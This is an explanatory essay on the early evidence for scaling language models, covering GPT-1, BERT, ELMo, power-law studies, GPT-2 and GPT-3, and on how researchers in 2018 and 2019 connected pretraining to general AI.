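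Developers can scale up a language model by training it longer on the same text, giving it more parameters, or training it on more text. All three require more computing power, and people often called them all "more compute". But an experiment that varies only one of them is weak evidence about the others.

### GPT-1 without fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues suspected that a network learns to do many language tasks because doing them helps it predict text. To check, they took the pretrained GPT-1, with no labelled examples and no new output layer, and turned four tasks into word prediction:

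- **Sentiment.** They added the word "very" to the end of a film review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.
- **Reading questions.** They put each candidate answer after the passage and question, and picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability.
- **Pronouns.** They replaced the pronoun with each of the two things it might refer to, and picked the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.
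- **Grammar.** They averaged the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens and accepted the sentence if the average was above a threshold.

To resolve "it" in "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too big", the pronoun method replaces "it" with "the cup" and then "the box", and compares the average log-probability the network gives to "was too big" in each case. If the average is −1.8 after "the cup" and −2.3 after "the box", the method correctly picks the cup, even though nobody has told the network what a pronoun is.

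The sentiment trick was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 91.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-1. Results on reading questions were much worse. OpenAI acknowledged that a simple "sliding-window" program, which looks for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and answer, did better. Networks with random weights scored no better than chance on these tests, so the abilities came from pretraining rather than from the way the questions were set up.

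Radford and colleagues plotted the four scores over the course of pretraining, and all of them rose steadily. The network stayed the same size and made 100 passes through the same 7,000 books, so only training time varied. The plot is therefore good evidence that longer training helped, but it doesn't directly show that a larger network or more books would have done better.

In another experiment, they copied only some of the pretrained layers into the network before fine-tuning it. Each extra layer helped, and copying all twelve improved results on MultiNLI by up to nine points. This shows that every layer had learned something useful, but the layers all came from one pretrained model, so we can't tell from this experiment what a larger model, such as one with 24 layers, would have learned.

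In its announcement, OpenAI went further than these experiments. It said that improvements in the language model were "well correlated" with improvements on other tasks, pointed out that GPT-1 had used a single machine and about 5 GB of text, and concluded that there was "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data. That conclusion depended on bigger models and more text improving word prediction, which other researchers had already shown. It also assumed that better prediction would keep raising task scores when it came from size or data instead of longer training, which was a reasonable guess in June 2018.

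The announcement also estimated how much computing GPT-1 had used. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, a thousand trillion operations per second for one day:

8 processors × 30 days × 12 trillion operations per second × 0.33 ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

The factor of 0.33 accounts for the processors running at about a third of their top speed. OpenAI listed the amount of computing required among GPT-1's drawbacks, since many earlier systems had been trained on a single processor, but it also described the hardware as "commodity".

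### BERT's evidence on model size

Devlin and colleagues did vary the size of BERT's network. They pretrained six versions on the same text with the same procedure, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The table gives average accuracy on development data. Width is the number of entries in each word's vector. Perplexity is measured on hidden words, so it can't be compared with ELMo's.

| Network | MultiNLI | Film-review sentiment | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Perplexity |
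|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 768, 12 attention heads | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 5.84 |
| 6 layers, width 768, 3 heads | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 5.24 |
| 6 layers, width 768, 12 heads | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 4.68 |
| 12 layers, width 768, 12 heads (smaller BERT) | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 3.99 |
| 12 layers, width 1,024, 16 heads | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 3.54 |
| 24 layers, width 1,024, 16 heads (larger BERT) | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 3.23 |

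Each model in the table has lower perplexity and higher scores on all three measures than the one above it, but not every step is an increase in size. The two six-layer models have the same number of parameters, because attention heads only divide a layer's width into separate calculations, yet going from three heads to twelve still added 1.3 points on MultiNLI. The last three rows are clearer evidence about the effect of size, and there the gains continue up to the largest model the team trained.

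Devlin and colleagues wrote that researchers had known for years that larger models do better on large tasks such as translation. They believed they were the first to show that "extreme model sizes" also help on very small tasks, given enough pretraining. This was surprising because the usual worry was that a big network would overfit a small dataset. Their main example is MRPC, which has 3,600 training pairs, but the gain there from the 110-million-parameter model to the 340-million one is only 1.1 points. Their GLUE test results support the claim better. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1%, and on CoLA, which has 8,500, the score rose from 52.1 to 60.5. But the larger model sometimes failed completely on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on development data.

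Training time mattered less. The smaller BERT gained almost one point of accuracy on MultiNLI when pretraining went from 500,000 steps to a million, or about 40 passes through the training text.

The BERT paper does not cleanly isolate the effect of more pretraining text. Its closest comparison is the left-to-right version of BERT, which was pretrained on more text than GPT-1 but only matched it on MultiNLI. If anything, this suggests that extra text alone did little for that task.

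### Larger models that barely helped

Two months before BERT, ELMo's lead author Matthew Peters, with Neumann and colleagues, published a less encouraging result in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018). They trained a four-layer version of ELMo on the same sentences as the original two-layer version. The number of parameters in the LSTM layers doubled from 76 million to 151 million, and perplexity fell from 39.7 to 37.5.

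| Task | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (MultiNLI) | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Working out who did what to whom | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Analysing sentence structure | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Finding names | 91.7 | 91.5 |

The drop on named-entity recognition is within the variation between runs, so the results amount to a small gain on one task and little change on the others. On MultiNLI, doubling the LSTM layers removed about 2.5% of the errors. Going from BERT's smaller version to its larger one removed about 9% for each doubling in size.

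The LSTM model *context2vec* was a forerunner of BERT's masking. Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan (2016) mentioned in passing that increasing its size from 200 to 600 units helped, but that a further increase to 1,000 did not.

The BERT paper first appeared in October 2018, and its May 2019 revision added a discussion of both results to the section on model size. Both earlier studies used frozen networks, so a separate task system had to learn from scratch how to use their output. Devlin and colleagues hypothesized that because fine-tuning adds very few new weights, even a small dataset might be enough to benefit from a larger network. This is plausible, but they did not test it by freezing BERT at both sizes. The kind of network could also explain the difference.

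In August 2018, readers had one direct comparison of model sizes for ELMo-type systems, and its results barely changed with size. Peters and colleagues still listed as an open question how far results would improve by "simply scaling up model size or data size", and called very large models and datasets a natural direction to explore. In the next paragraph, they suggested building explicit grammar into the models, because a network that sees only words in order has to learn everything else from scratch.

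### Power laws and the supply of computing

The most thorough evidence on scale was older than all four systems, and came from speech and translation engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, spent about 50 years of processor time training networks on larger and larger portions of several datasets, and adjusting the size of the network to suit each portion. In every field they tried, the error followed a power law:

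ε(*m*) = α *m*^β

Here *m* is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. From the exponents, one can work out how much more data it would take to halve the error if the curve continued:

| Task | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognizing speech | −0.299 | 10 times |
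| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Word prediction improved more slowly with added data than any other task tested. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy", which a reader could easily have taken as bad news.

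The error in the last row is the average of −log P for the correct word, not a percentage of wrong answers, so the row looks worse than it is. Halving this error means taking the square root of the perplexity, which would bring a model from 40 down to 6.3, a very large improvement. Ten times as much text would cut the error by 14% and the perplexity from 40 to about 24. The best network for that much text would be about five times as large, since model size grew roughly as *m*^0.7.

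Two other findings favoured scale over better design. LSTMs and a very different type of network had almost exactly the same exponent on word prediction, so in these experiments a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. The curves also did not level off on any real task. Hestness and colleagues expected them to level off eventually, because some words are unpredictable, but they reached the limits of their computing power first.

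The earlier study measured only how well a model predicts more text of the same kind. It did not show that lower error helps a model answer questions or do any other task it had not trained on. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-1 announcement provided the first rough evidence of that link. Together, the two documents contained most of the argument for scaling, though the evidence in each was limited.

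There was also no formula yet for the effect of model size. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called the pattern in Hestness and colleagues' data "strikingly consistent" but objected that they gave no efficient way to find the right network for a given amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) likewise says that earlier studies of model size had not described its effect in a form that allowed prediction.

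In May 2018, a month before GPT-1, OpenAI published the analysis "AI and Compute." It estimated that the amount of computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3, OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, was about 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

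That is more than 1,900 times what GPT-1 used, so even with no further progress in chips, somebody could have increased the computing used to train a language model by that factor without breaking the existing record. However, "AI and Compute" measured how much computing people were using, and most of its largest examples came from games and vision. It could not show what more computing would do for a language model.

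### An illustrative extrapolation

What would a reader have predicted from BERT's own numbers? The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast from the time. Between 110 million and 340 million parameters, the error on MultiNLI fell from 15.6% to 13.4%. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, then

error = 13.4% × (*N* / 340 million)^−0.135

A model a hundred times larger, with 34 billion parameters, would have an error of 13.4% × 0.54, or about 7%.

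Many different curves fit two data points. If each tripling of size removed the same number of percentage points, rather than the same share of the errors, the predicted error rate would be a little over 4%. People also disagree about the right label for some MultiNLI items, so no model could reach zero errors.

The calculation also treats the whole improvement as an effect of size, although BERT was undertrained for its size. The full RoBERTa had the same dimensions as the larger BERT, and better training on roughly the same text raised MultiNLI accuracy from 86.6% to 89.0%. Using ten times as much text raised it to 89.3%, and training five times longer on that text raised it to 90.2%. According to the formula above, reducing the error that much would have required a model ten times larger.

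Even so, the line was fairly accurate for Google's T5, an 11-billion-parameter model released in October 2019. It gives an error of 8.4%, and T5's actual error on the test data was 7.8%. The close match is partly luck, since T5 had a different design and was trained on far more text.

Someone who drew this line in October 2018 and believed it would have correctly predicted that a three-way multiple-choice test had little room left for improvement. They could not have used it to predict whether a larger model could translate, add numbers or write a computer program, because the score measures only one skill and the model gets hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of it. GPT-1's scores without fine-tuning were much less impressive, and one was worse than that of a program that counts matching words, but they were evidence about abilities nobody had trained the model for.

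### GPT-2

OpenAI followed up those results in February 2019 with *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, in which Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models on WebText, a new collection of eight million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, they took links from the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three net votes. The smallest model was the size of GPT-1, the second smallest was the size of the larger BERT, and the largest was GPT-2.

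"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 GPT-2 paper, also explained why a word predictor might learn to do other tasks. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of such tasks. On one page, someone who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds better in French: "parfum". A model that can translate has a better chance of predicting that last word. Answers to questions and summaries of articles also appear in ordinary text, so a large enough model should learn to produce them because doing so lowers its prediction error.

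All four models were trained on the same text, which makes this a cleaner test of the effect of size than anything from 2018. None of them was trained on the tests below. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
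| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 8.6 | 17.5 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The best earlier systems had scored 59.2% on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 18.3 on the Wikipedia articles. Radford and colleagues checked whether test passages had appeared in GPT-2's training data, WebText. When they dropped every LAMBADA passage that shared an eight-word run with WebText, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

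GPT-2 did poorly on most tasks further from plain word prediction. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model, but specialized systems with a search engine answered 30 to 50%. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article to prompt a summary, the result scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. The researchers were still surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

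OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called these abilities "rudimentary", and the paper described them as far from usable in practice. The absolute scores were weak, but Radford and colleagues wrote that the scaling trends reported by Hestness and colleagues seemed to hold for individual tasks, though with much more noise, and to continue past a billion parameters. The largest model's error on WebText was still falling when they stopped training.

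### From SuperGLUE to GPT-3

By spring 2019, fine-tuned models were close to human scores on GLUE, so its developers released SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks meant to stay difficult for longer. BERT scored 69.0 on it, and people scored 89.8. About five months later, in October, T5 scored 88.9, within one point of the human score.

T5's developers also tested ways to use four times as much computing. Their baseline model averaged 83.3 on GLUE. Training it four times longer gave 85.3, using a model four times larger gave 85.9, and doubling both size and training time gave 86.2. At that scale, increasing either one helped about equally, and increasing both helped most.

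In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, gave formulas for the effect of scale. A transformer's prediction error falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing used, as long as the other two aren't limiting it. The exponent for parameters was −0.076, so a model ten times larger has an error about 16% lower. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training large models on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size. It was trained with the same amount of computing and over four times as much text. This result changed the estimate of the best balance between model size and data, but did not cast doubt on scaling itself.

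GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and had 175 billion parameters. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 3,800 times as much computing as GPT-1 but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate in "AI and Compute", that increase over GPT-1 would have taken about three and a half years. OpenAI did it in two because language models had started with far less computing than the largest training runs of the time.

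GPT-3's developers trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up, on the same amount of text. They tested them mainly by putting a few worked examples in the input and asking for the next answer, without changing the weights. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Its translations from French scored 39.2 on BLEU, but it had been trained on much more French than GPT-2, so size alone does not explain that result. On SuperGLUE it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above BERT fine-tuned on the full training sets and far below T5. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

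*The Scaling Hypothesis* records that this surprised even its author, who followed the subject closely. The author had thought the curves were starting to bend and would make further scaling hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. The essay also notes that although GPT-3's error on the standard language-modelling tests was predictable, nobody looking at those scores would have guessed that it could write mostly working JavaScript tutorials or pick up a new task from a few examples. The same point applies to the extrapolation from BERT.

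As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems still start from a network pretrained to predict text.

### How much of this is due to pretraining?

Developers now add at least two more stages after pretraining, which is the best objection to treating today's models as a direct continuation of GPT-1. In instruction tuning, they train the model on many kinds of request paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If today's abilities come from these stages, the 2018 results were evidence for a smaller part of later progress than they seem in hindsight.

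The later stages of training make a large difference. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with such training to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The effect can be larger still for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, a jump nobody could have predicted from a curve of word-prediction error.

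But there is also good evidence that these stages depend on what the model learned in pretraining. For InstructGPT's largest version, they took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had used. It seems unlikely that a model could have learned English, geography and programming with so little compute. (Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so this percentage is no longer a guide to current systems.) Google researchers found in 2021 that instruction tuning improved their largest models on new kinds of task but made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them.

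Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and pretraining provides one. Suppose a model gets a reward only for a correct answer and makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it is right one time in ten, there is an 81% chance that at least one attempt succeeds and can be reinforced. If it is right one time in a million, the chance is about 0.002%, so the model almost never gets a reward to learn from.

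Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning then adds. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model reliably find solutions it could already find occasionally. In their tests, pretrained models given hundreds of attempts per problem solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning. That fits the arithmetic above, but their experiments covered fairly short training runs on problems with known answers. They are a poor guide to systems that work for a day on a piece of software, where skill is mostly the ability to succeed reliably.

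*The Scaling Hypothesis* answered the question of whether GPT was part of general AI with "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and the evidence since then supports this. The essay borrowed AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of learning from raw data to a cake, learning from labelled examples to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since 2020. Instruction tuning, which uses labelled examples, is a direct descendant of the fine-tuning in GPT-1, but it trains a model on thousands of tasks at once instead of one.

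## Who said in 2018 that pretraining might lead to general AI

When OpenAI announced GPT-1 in June 2018, it said the model had "significant room for improvement", referring to scores on language tasks. In hindsight, the remark looks like the first step of a plan to build general AI. People wrote many similar sentences that year, so it matters exactly what each person claimed and whether they claimed it then or years later.

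### Four claims of increasing strength

People who welcomed the 2018 systems could have meant any of four things:

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained network learns a new language task better, or from fewer labelled examples, than a network that starts from random weights or word vectors. |
| One model | A single pretrained network can serve many different language tasks. |
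| Scaling | Larger models, more text and more computing will keep improving the results. |
| General AI | Continuing in this way would lead to a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. |

Each claim requires an assumption that the one above it does not. A researcher could believe that one model serves many tasks and still expect results to level off the following year. Someone could also accept the scaling claim only for language tests. They might expect a model ten times the size of BERT to get 95% of MultiNLI right, but think that planning or long-term memory would require a different kind of machine. To accept the general-AI claim, that person would have to believe that the gains would extend far beyond the tests and that pretraining would supply a large part of what general intelligence needs.

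The claim that pretraining might lead to general AI is also different from the belief that general AI might arrive soon. In 2018, people who held that belief often pointed to programs that had taught themselves to play games. Someone could accept that argument and admire GPT-1 without connecting the two.

### What researchers wrote about their own systems

Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT to a wide audience in May 2018 with *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models*. They wrote that deep learning had done well in language mainly on tasks with plenty of labelled data, such as translation, and that only institutions with huge datasets and clusters of computers had been able to use it. Classifying text was still hard, they said, although deep learning was at its best classifying images. They presented pretraining as a starting point for language tasks.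 In their paper, "universal" meant only that the same network and procedure worked for documents of different lengths and for different kinds of label.

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (June 2018), Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tested language models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. They used the same kind of pronoun substitution as GPT-1's developers. Fourteen models combined got 63.7% right, compared with a previous best of 52.8% and 50% for guessing. The models were trained without labelled examples, so Trinh and Le could fairly say that the models had learned some common sense from raw text. But some of that text came from web pages chosen because they shared wording with the questions, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining. The paper dealt only with commonsense reasoning and did not predict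 what much larger models would do.

The other paper, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, came from Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce, who had earlier developed CoVe. They rewrote ten tasks as questions about a passage, such as "What is the summary?" or "Is this review negative or positive?", and trained one network with no task-specific components on all ten together. This was the boldest version in 2018 of the claim that one model could handle many tasks, and GPT-2's developers later cited it as evidence that a model's task can be specified in ordinary language. However, the network learned from labelled data for all ten tasks, so a reader could conclude that general language systems were possible without concluding that word prediction was the way to build them.

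Ruder, a well-known commentator on the field, treated these results as transfer learning, a familiar category. His mid-2018 newsletter, *Transfer learning, Chris Olah, Software 2.0, NMT with attention notebook*, listed ELMo, OpenAI's transformer and the Decathlon together under the news that "transfer learning is getting hotter".

OpenAI made the scaling claim in its announcement of GPT-1, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018). It hoped other researchers would try the idea on "larger and more diverse datasets", and argued that because learning from raw text doesn't need human labels, it benefits directly from growth in computing power and available text. OpenAI was most excited about its results on three datasets that seemed to require knowledge of the world. One of them, COPA, asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, such as whether a man broke his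 toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. GPT-1 raised the record on COPA from 71.2% to 78.6%, and OpenAI concluded that there was hope for developing "complex language understanding capabilities" in this way.

The announcement sets a large ambition for language but does not mention general AI. It also acknowledges that books and web pages give an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture of the world, and that researchers had found some kinds of information hard to learn from text. Anyone who believed that pretraining might lead to general AI would have had to address this drawback.

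In October, Devlin and colleagues presented BERT as one pretrained model that needed only an extra output layer to set records on "a wide range of tasks". They also found that larger networks performed better, which was some of the year's best evidence for scaling, but they did not predict further gains.

### What researchers told the press

Journalists asked broader questions that technical papers usually leave out. In September, WIRED's *AI can recognize images but can it* (2018) discussed Ruder's comparison with ImageNet and described how the new models eased the shortage of labelled data. When Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley, added ELMo to a program that maps the grammatical structure of sentences, it became the most accurate in the world by a surprisingly wide margin. He said that a few years earlier he wouldn't have been sure such accuracy was possible.

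Pretraining had just beaten Klein's expectations, but he still thought it was unclear how much the results could improve with more data. WIRED's article ends by suggesting that AI as fluent as a person "may require a new approach entirely". Matthew Peters, who led the ELMo team, said that the models learn "fundamental properties of language", but he wanted other researchers to test how robust they were. The article therefore supports the one-model claim but leaves the scaling claim open.

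By November, after BERT, the tone had changed. Cade Metz (2018), in the New York Times article *Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence*, collected the views of seven researchers and executives. Jeff Dean, who oversaw Google's AI work, made the year's clearest scaling claim from outside OpenAI. He expected ever larger amounts of processing power to produce machines that handle language better, and called BERT "a first thrust in that direction" and "actually not all that big in terms of where we want to go". Jacob Devlin similarly said that the ideas behind BERT were years old and had begun to work because modern hardware could process much more data.

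Others were impressed but less specific. Ruder called systems like BERT a "wake-up call" for researchers who had assumed that language technology had hit a ceiling, and saw "so much untapped potential". Samuel Bowman described the technology as a step toward "still-faraway goals in A.I.", giving the example of a system that could summarize large, messy collections of information to help people make decisions. Jeremy Howard talked about automating or assisting the work of lawyers and doctors, and about social media bots that people would mistake for humans. These consequences are serious, and Howard's examples in particular turned out to be well chosen, but good language software could produce all of them without being general AI.

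Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closest to describing a path to general AI. He thought language research had changed direction and called it a moment of "explosive progress". But he also thought machines were still a long way from human common sense, even though BERT had just passed his institute's test of it.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued that a run of record results makes the whole field look as if it is moving faster than it is, because researchers work on the tasks where they can make progress and avoid those where they can't. His objection applies well to benchmarks that researchers chose for themselves. It is weaker against GPT-1's tests without fine-tuning, where the same model improved on several tasks it had not been specifically trained to do.

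### Sutskever and Brockman on general AI

OpenAI's leaders talked about general AI in public. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the research director, lectured to an MIT course on general AI on February 1, 2018, according to the later summary *Ilya Sutskever*. The recording, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), went online on April 25, almost seven weeks before GPT-1.

Sutskever's route to general intelligence in that lecture was self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the difficulty stays right for learning. More computing power also produces more games to learn from, which he described as turning "compute into data". In about five months, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had gone from random play to beating a world champion in one-on-one matches.

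He then extended the idea from a game to a "society of agents". He suggested that human brains grew because our ancestors' survival came to depend on dealing with other people who also had large brains. Artificial agents that had to live together might likewise develop language, negotiation, trade and politics. He concluded that the agents' abilities should rise very quickly if such a society is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge and if the Dota program's rapid improvement carries over to it. In his argument, the agents develop language because they need it to deal with one another, and reading human text plays no part.

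Language models came up only when an audience member asked about them, saying that understanding language was probably an important step toward general AI and that the state of language models was "pretty abysmal". Sutskever agreed that the situation was far from great, but said that "simply training bigger, deeper language models will go surprisingly far". He imagined one with a thousand layers and thought the computing power for it would be available very soon.

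This strong, early claim about scaling was right. In the same answer, though, Sutskever said that deep learning was missing "fundamental things" and that this kept researchers from really solving the problem. His example was that networks were trained and then frozen, even though he thought the real generality lay in the learning process. He expected some form of training during use to provide another important boost. So four months before GPT-1, Sutskever was hopeful about larger language models and had a theory of how general AI might emerge, but he mostly didn't connect the two.

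The following summer, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and chief technology officer, introduced a match between people and the team version of the Dota program. In *OpenAI Five intro*, he told the audience that OpenAI existed to make sure machines as smart as humans would benefit everyone. He called Dota "a great training ground for AI" because it involves teamwork, incomplete information and an enormous number of possible situations.

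A month later, Brockman added language to the list. The abstract for his September 6 talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018), cites robotic manipulation, Dota 2 and "unprecedented language understanding" as recent achievements, and attributes all three to simple ideas combined with large amounts of computation. He planned to discuss the "increasing generality of these systems" and what it implied for creating safe general AI.

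The language achievement is almost certainly GPT-1, which OpenAI had announced three months earlier. Of these 2018 statements, the abstract therefore comes closest to claiming that pretraining might lead to general AI. Brockman treated a pretrained language model as one of three signs that scaled-up deep learning was becoming more general, and he based his conclusion about general AI on all three. He did not suggest that scaling the language model alone would lead to general AI, and his argument would have worked with only the robotics and Dota results.

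Sutskever's best-known statement from the year came on November 9 at the AI Frontiers Conference. He said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a news report on the talk, lists his evidence:

- The error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016.
- The BLEU score for translating English into French had risen from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018.
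- Neural networks could generate convincing, varied images.
- Programs had beaten professional players at Go and Dota 2.
- The computing used to train networks had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years.

Synced's report on Sutskever's talk does not mention GPT-1. The only item about language is translation, where researchers were measuring progress on a single task, and that progress doesn't show whether a pretrained network can do many tasks. Sutskever may have shown a slide on GPT-1 that the journalist left out, but even then GPT-1 can't have been central to the talk. Synced also lists unsupervised learning, which OpenAI had just used to pretrain GPT-1, among the problems that researchers had yet to solve.

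Ruder mentioned both near-term AGI and BERT in a late 2018 newsletter, *ML on code, Understanding RNNs, Deep Latent Variable Models*, but did not connect them. He recommended a talk by Brockman called "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" and quoted its conclusion, which was nearly the same sentence as Sutskever's. Under a separate heading, he gave his own view of where language processing was going. He was excited that BERT now covered many languages and that programs were learning to translate without translated examples, because both might help languages with little labelled data. He also shared an article arguing that access to large amounts of computing was becoming less of a barrier, and added that outside the very cutting edge, computing requirements were "falling rapidly".

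### The reception of GPT-2

In February 2019, GPT-2 gave people a reason to connect pretraining with general AI. Radford and colleagues presented it as a move away from narrow systems, each good at one task, toward more general ones that could do many tasks and would eventually not need a labelled dataset for each. Of the four claims, they defended the scaling claim and a version of the one-model claim that no longer depended on fine-tuning, but they made no argument about general AI.

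Most of the public discussion of GPT-2 was about misuse and forged text rather than general AI. OpenAI at first withheld the largest model because people might misuse it, and its sample texts were good enough to make that seem reasonable. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, GPT-2 was the biggest news in artificial intelligence for several weeks. When she gave a smaller, public version the false statement that vaccines cause autism, it continued with a passage she found "stunningly articulate" and terrifying. On *Episode #32* of the podcast Practical AI, the hosts were also astonished by the writing, and asked how anyone would know whether a person or a program had produced a text.

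On February 19, 2019, five days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander published "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". He was struck that a program trained only to predict text had also learned to translate and summarize a little, and he thought this was a clue to how general abilities might arise. He did not think GPT-2 was close to general AI. But Alexander, an outsider to the field, connected word prediction to general intelligence more directly than OpenAI's leaders are known to have done in their 2018 talks.

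Sutskever was more cautious when Byron Reese interviewed him in the months after GPT-2. In Reese, *Episode 85*, he said that unsupervised learning was beginning to "show signs of life" in recent language-model work, and that general AI would certainly make heavy use of it. Here he did link language pretraining to general AI, as one ingredient. He also said that "important missing pieces exist", and that nobody knew whether general AI would take years or decades. His main argument that people could build general AI at all was that the human brain is made of matter, which obeys rules that people can study. As further evidence, he said that one learning method already worked for vision, speech, games and language, with GPT-2 as one example among several, much as GPT-1 had been for Brockman.

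### What Howard and Amodei remember

Two people close to the work have since described what they thought at the time. In 2025, Howard wrote that he had created ULMFiT because he believed that pretraining on a large body of general text and then fine-tuning was the right way to make "generally capable NLP models". He added that hardly anyone else agreed, and that large language models had developed mostly as he planned.

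The first part of this fits the record well, since ULMFiT was a general method and Howard and Ruder had argued in print that language modelling was the ideal pretraining task. Even taken literally, "generally capable NLP models" is the one-model claim, because it is about language tasks. It is harder to confirm that later systems followed a plan. The ULMFiT paper covered only classification, and its suggestion that question answering and inference might need new methods doesn't read like a plan for systems that would do both without fine-tuning.

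Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2018 and now runs Anthropic. In a 2026 interview (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), he described an apparently internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he had argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients. He recalled seven: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Predicting text was one such training goal, and winning rewards in a game was another.

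Amodei said he had held this view since 2017, and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. If the second remark is accurate, the document can't date from 2017, because OpenAI announced GPT-1 on June 11, 2018. But he also placed the document a couple of years before Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which appeared in March 2019, and that favours 2017. He spoke of Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have been thinking of early results inside OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that he formed the idea in 2017 and wrote it up around the middle of 2018, but only a dated copy could confirm that.

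Amodei said the document "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", so its date is less important. It also covered robotics and games, which makes it similar to Brockman's argument of September 2018. Amodei doesn't describe it as a forecast that text prediction would lead to general AI. He said he first saw "the scaling" in 2019 and was about 50% confident at the time, which he thought was far higher than anyone else's confidence.

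Amodei also told Patel that because GPT-1 had trained on a narrow set of books, getting better at predicting those books did not carry over well to other text. He saw real generalization only with GPT-2, which trained on a much broader collection of web pages. For example, the model could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relation between them. In June 2018, however, OpenAI had written that improvements in GPT-1's word prediction were well correlated with improvements on other tasks. The two accounts concern somewhat different measurements, but they give different impressions of how promising GPT-1 looked to people at OpenAI.

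The later summary of Sutskever's MIT lecture calls his answer about language models the "most prophetic exchange" of the session. It paraphrases his forecast about bigger models but omits his statement in the same answer that fundamental things were missing. The summary therefore makes him sound closer to claiming that pretraining might lead to general AI than his own words do.

### Private belief and public silence

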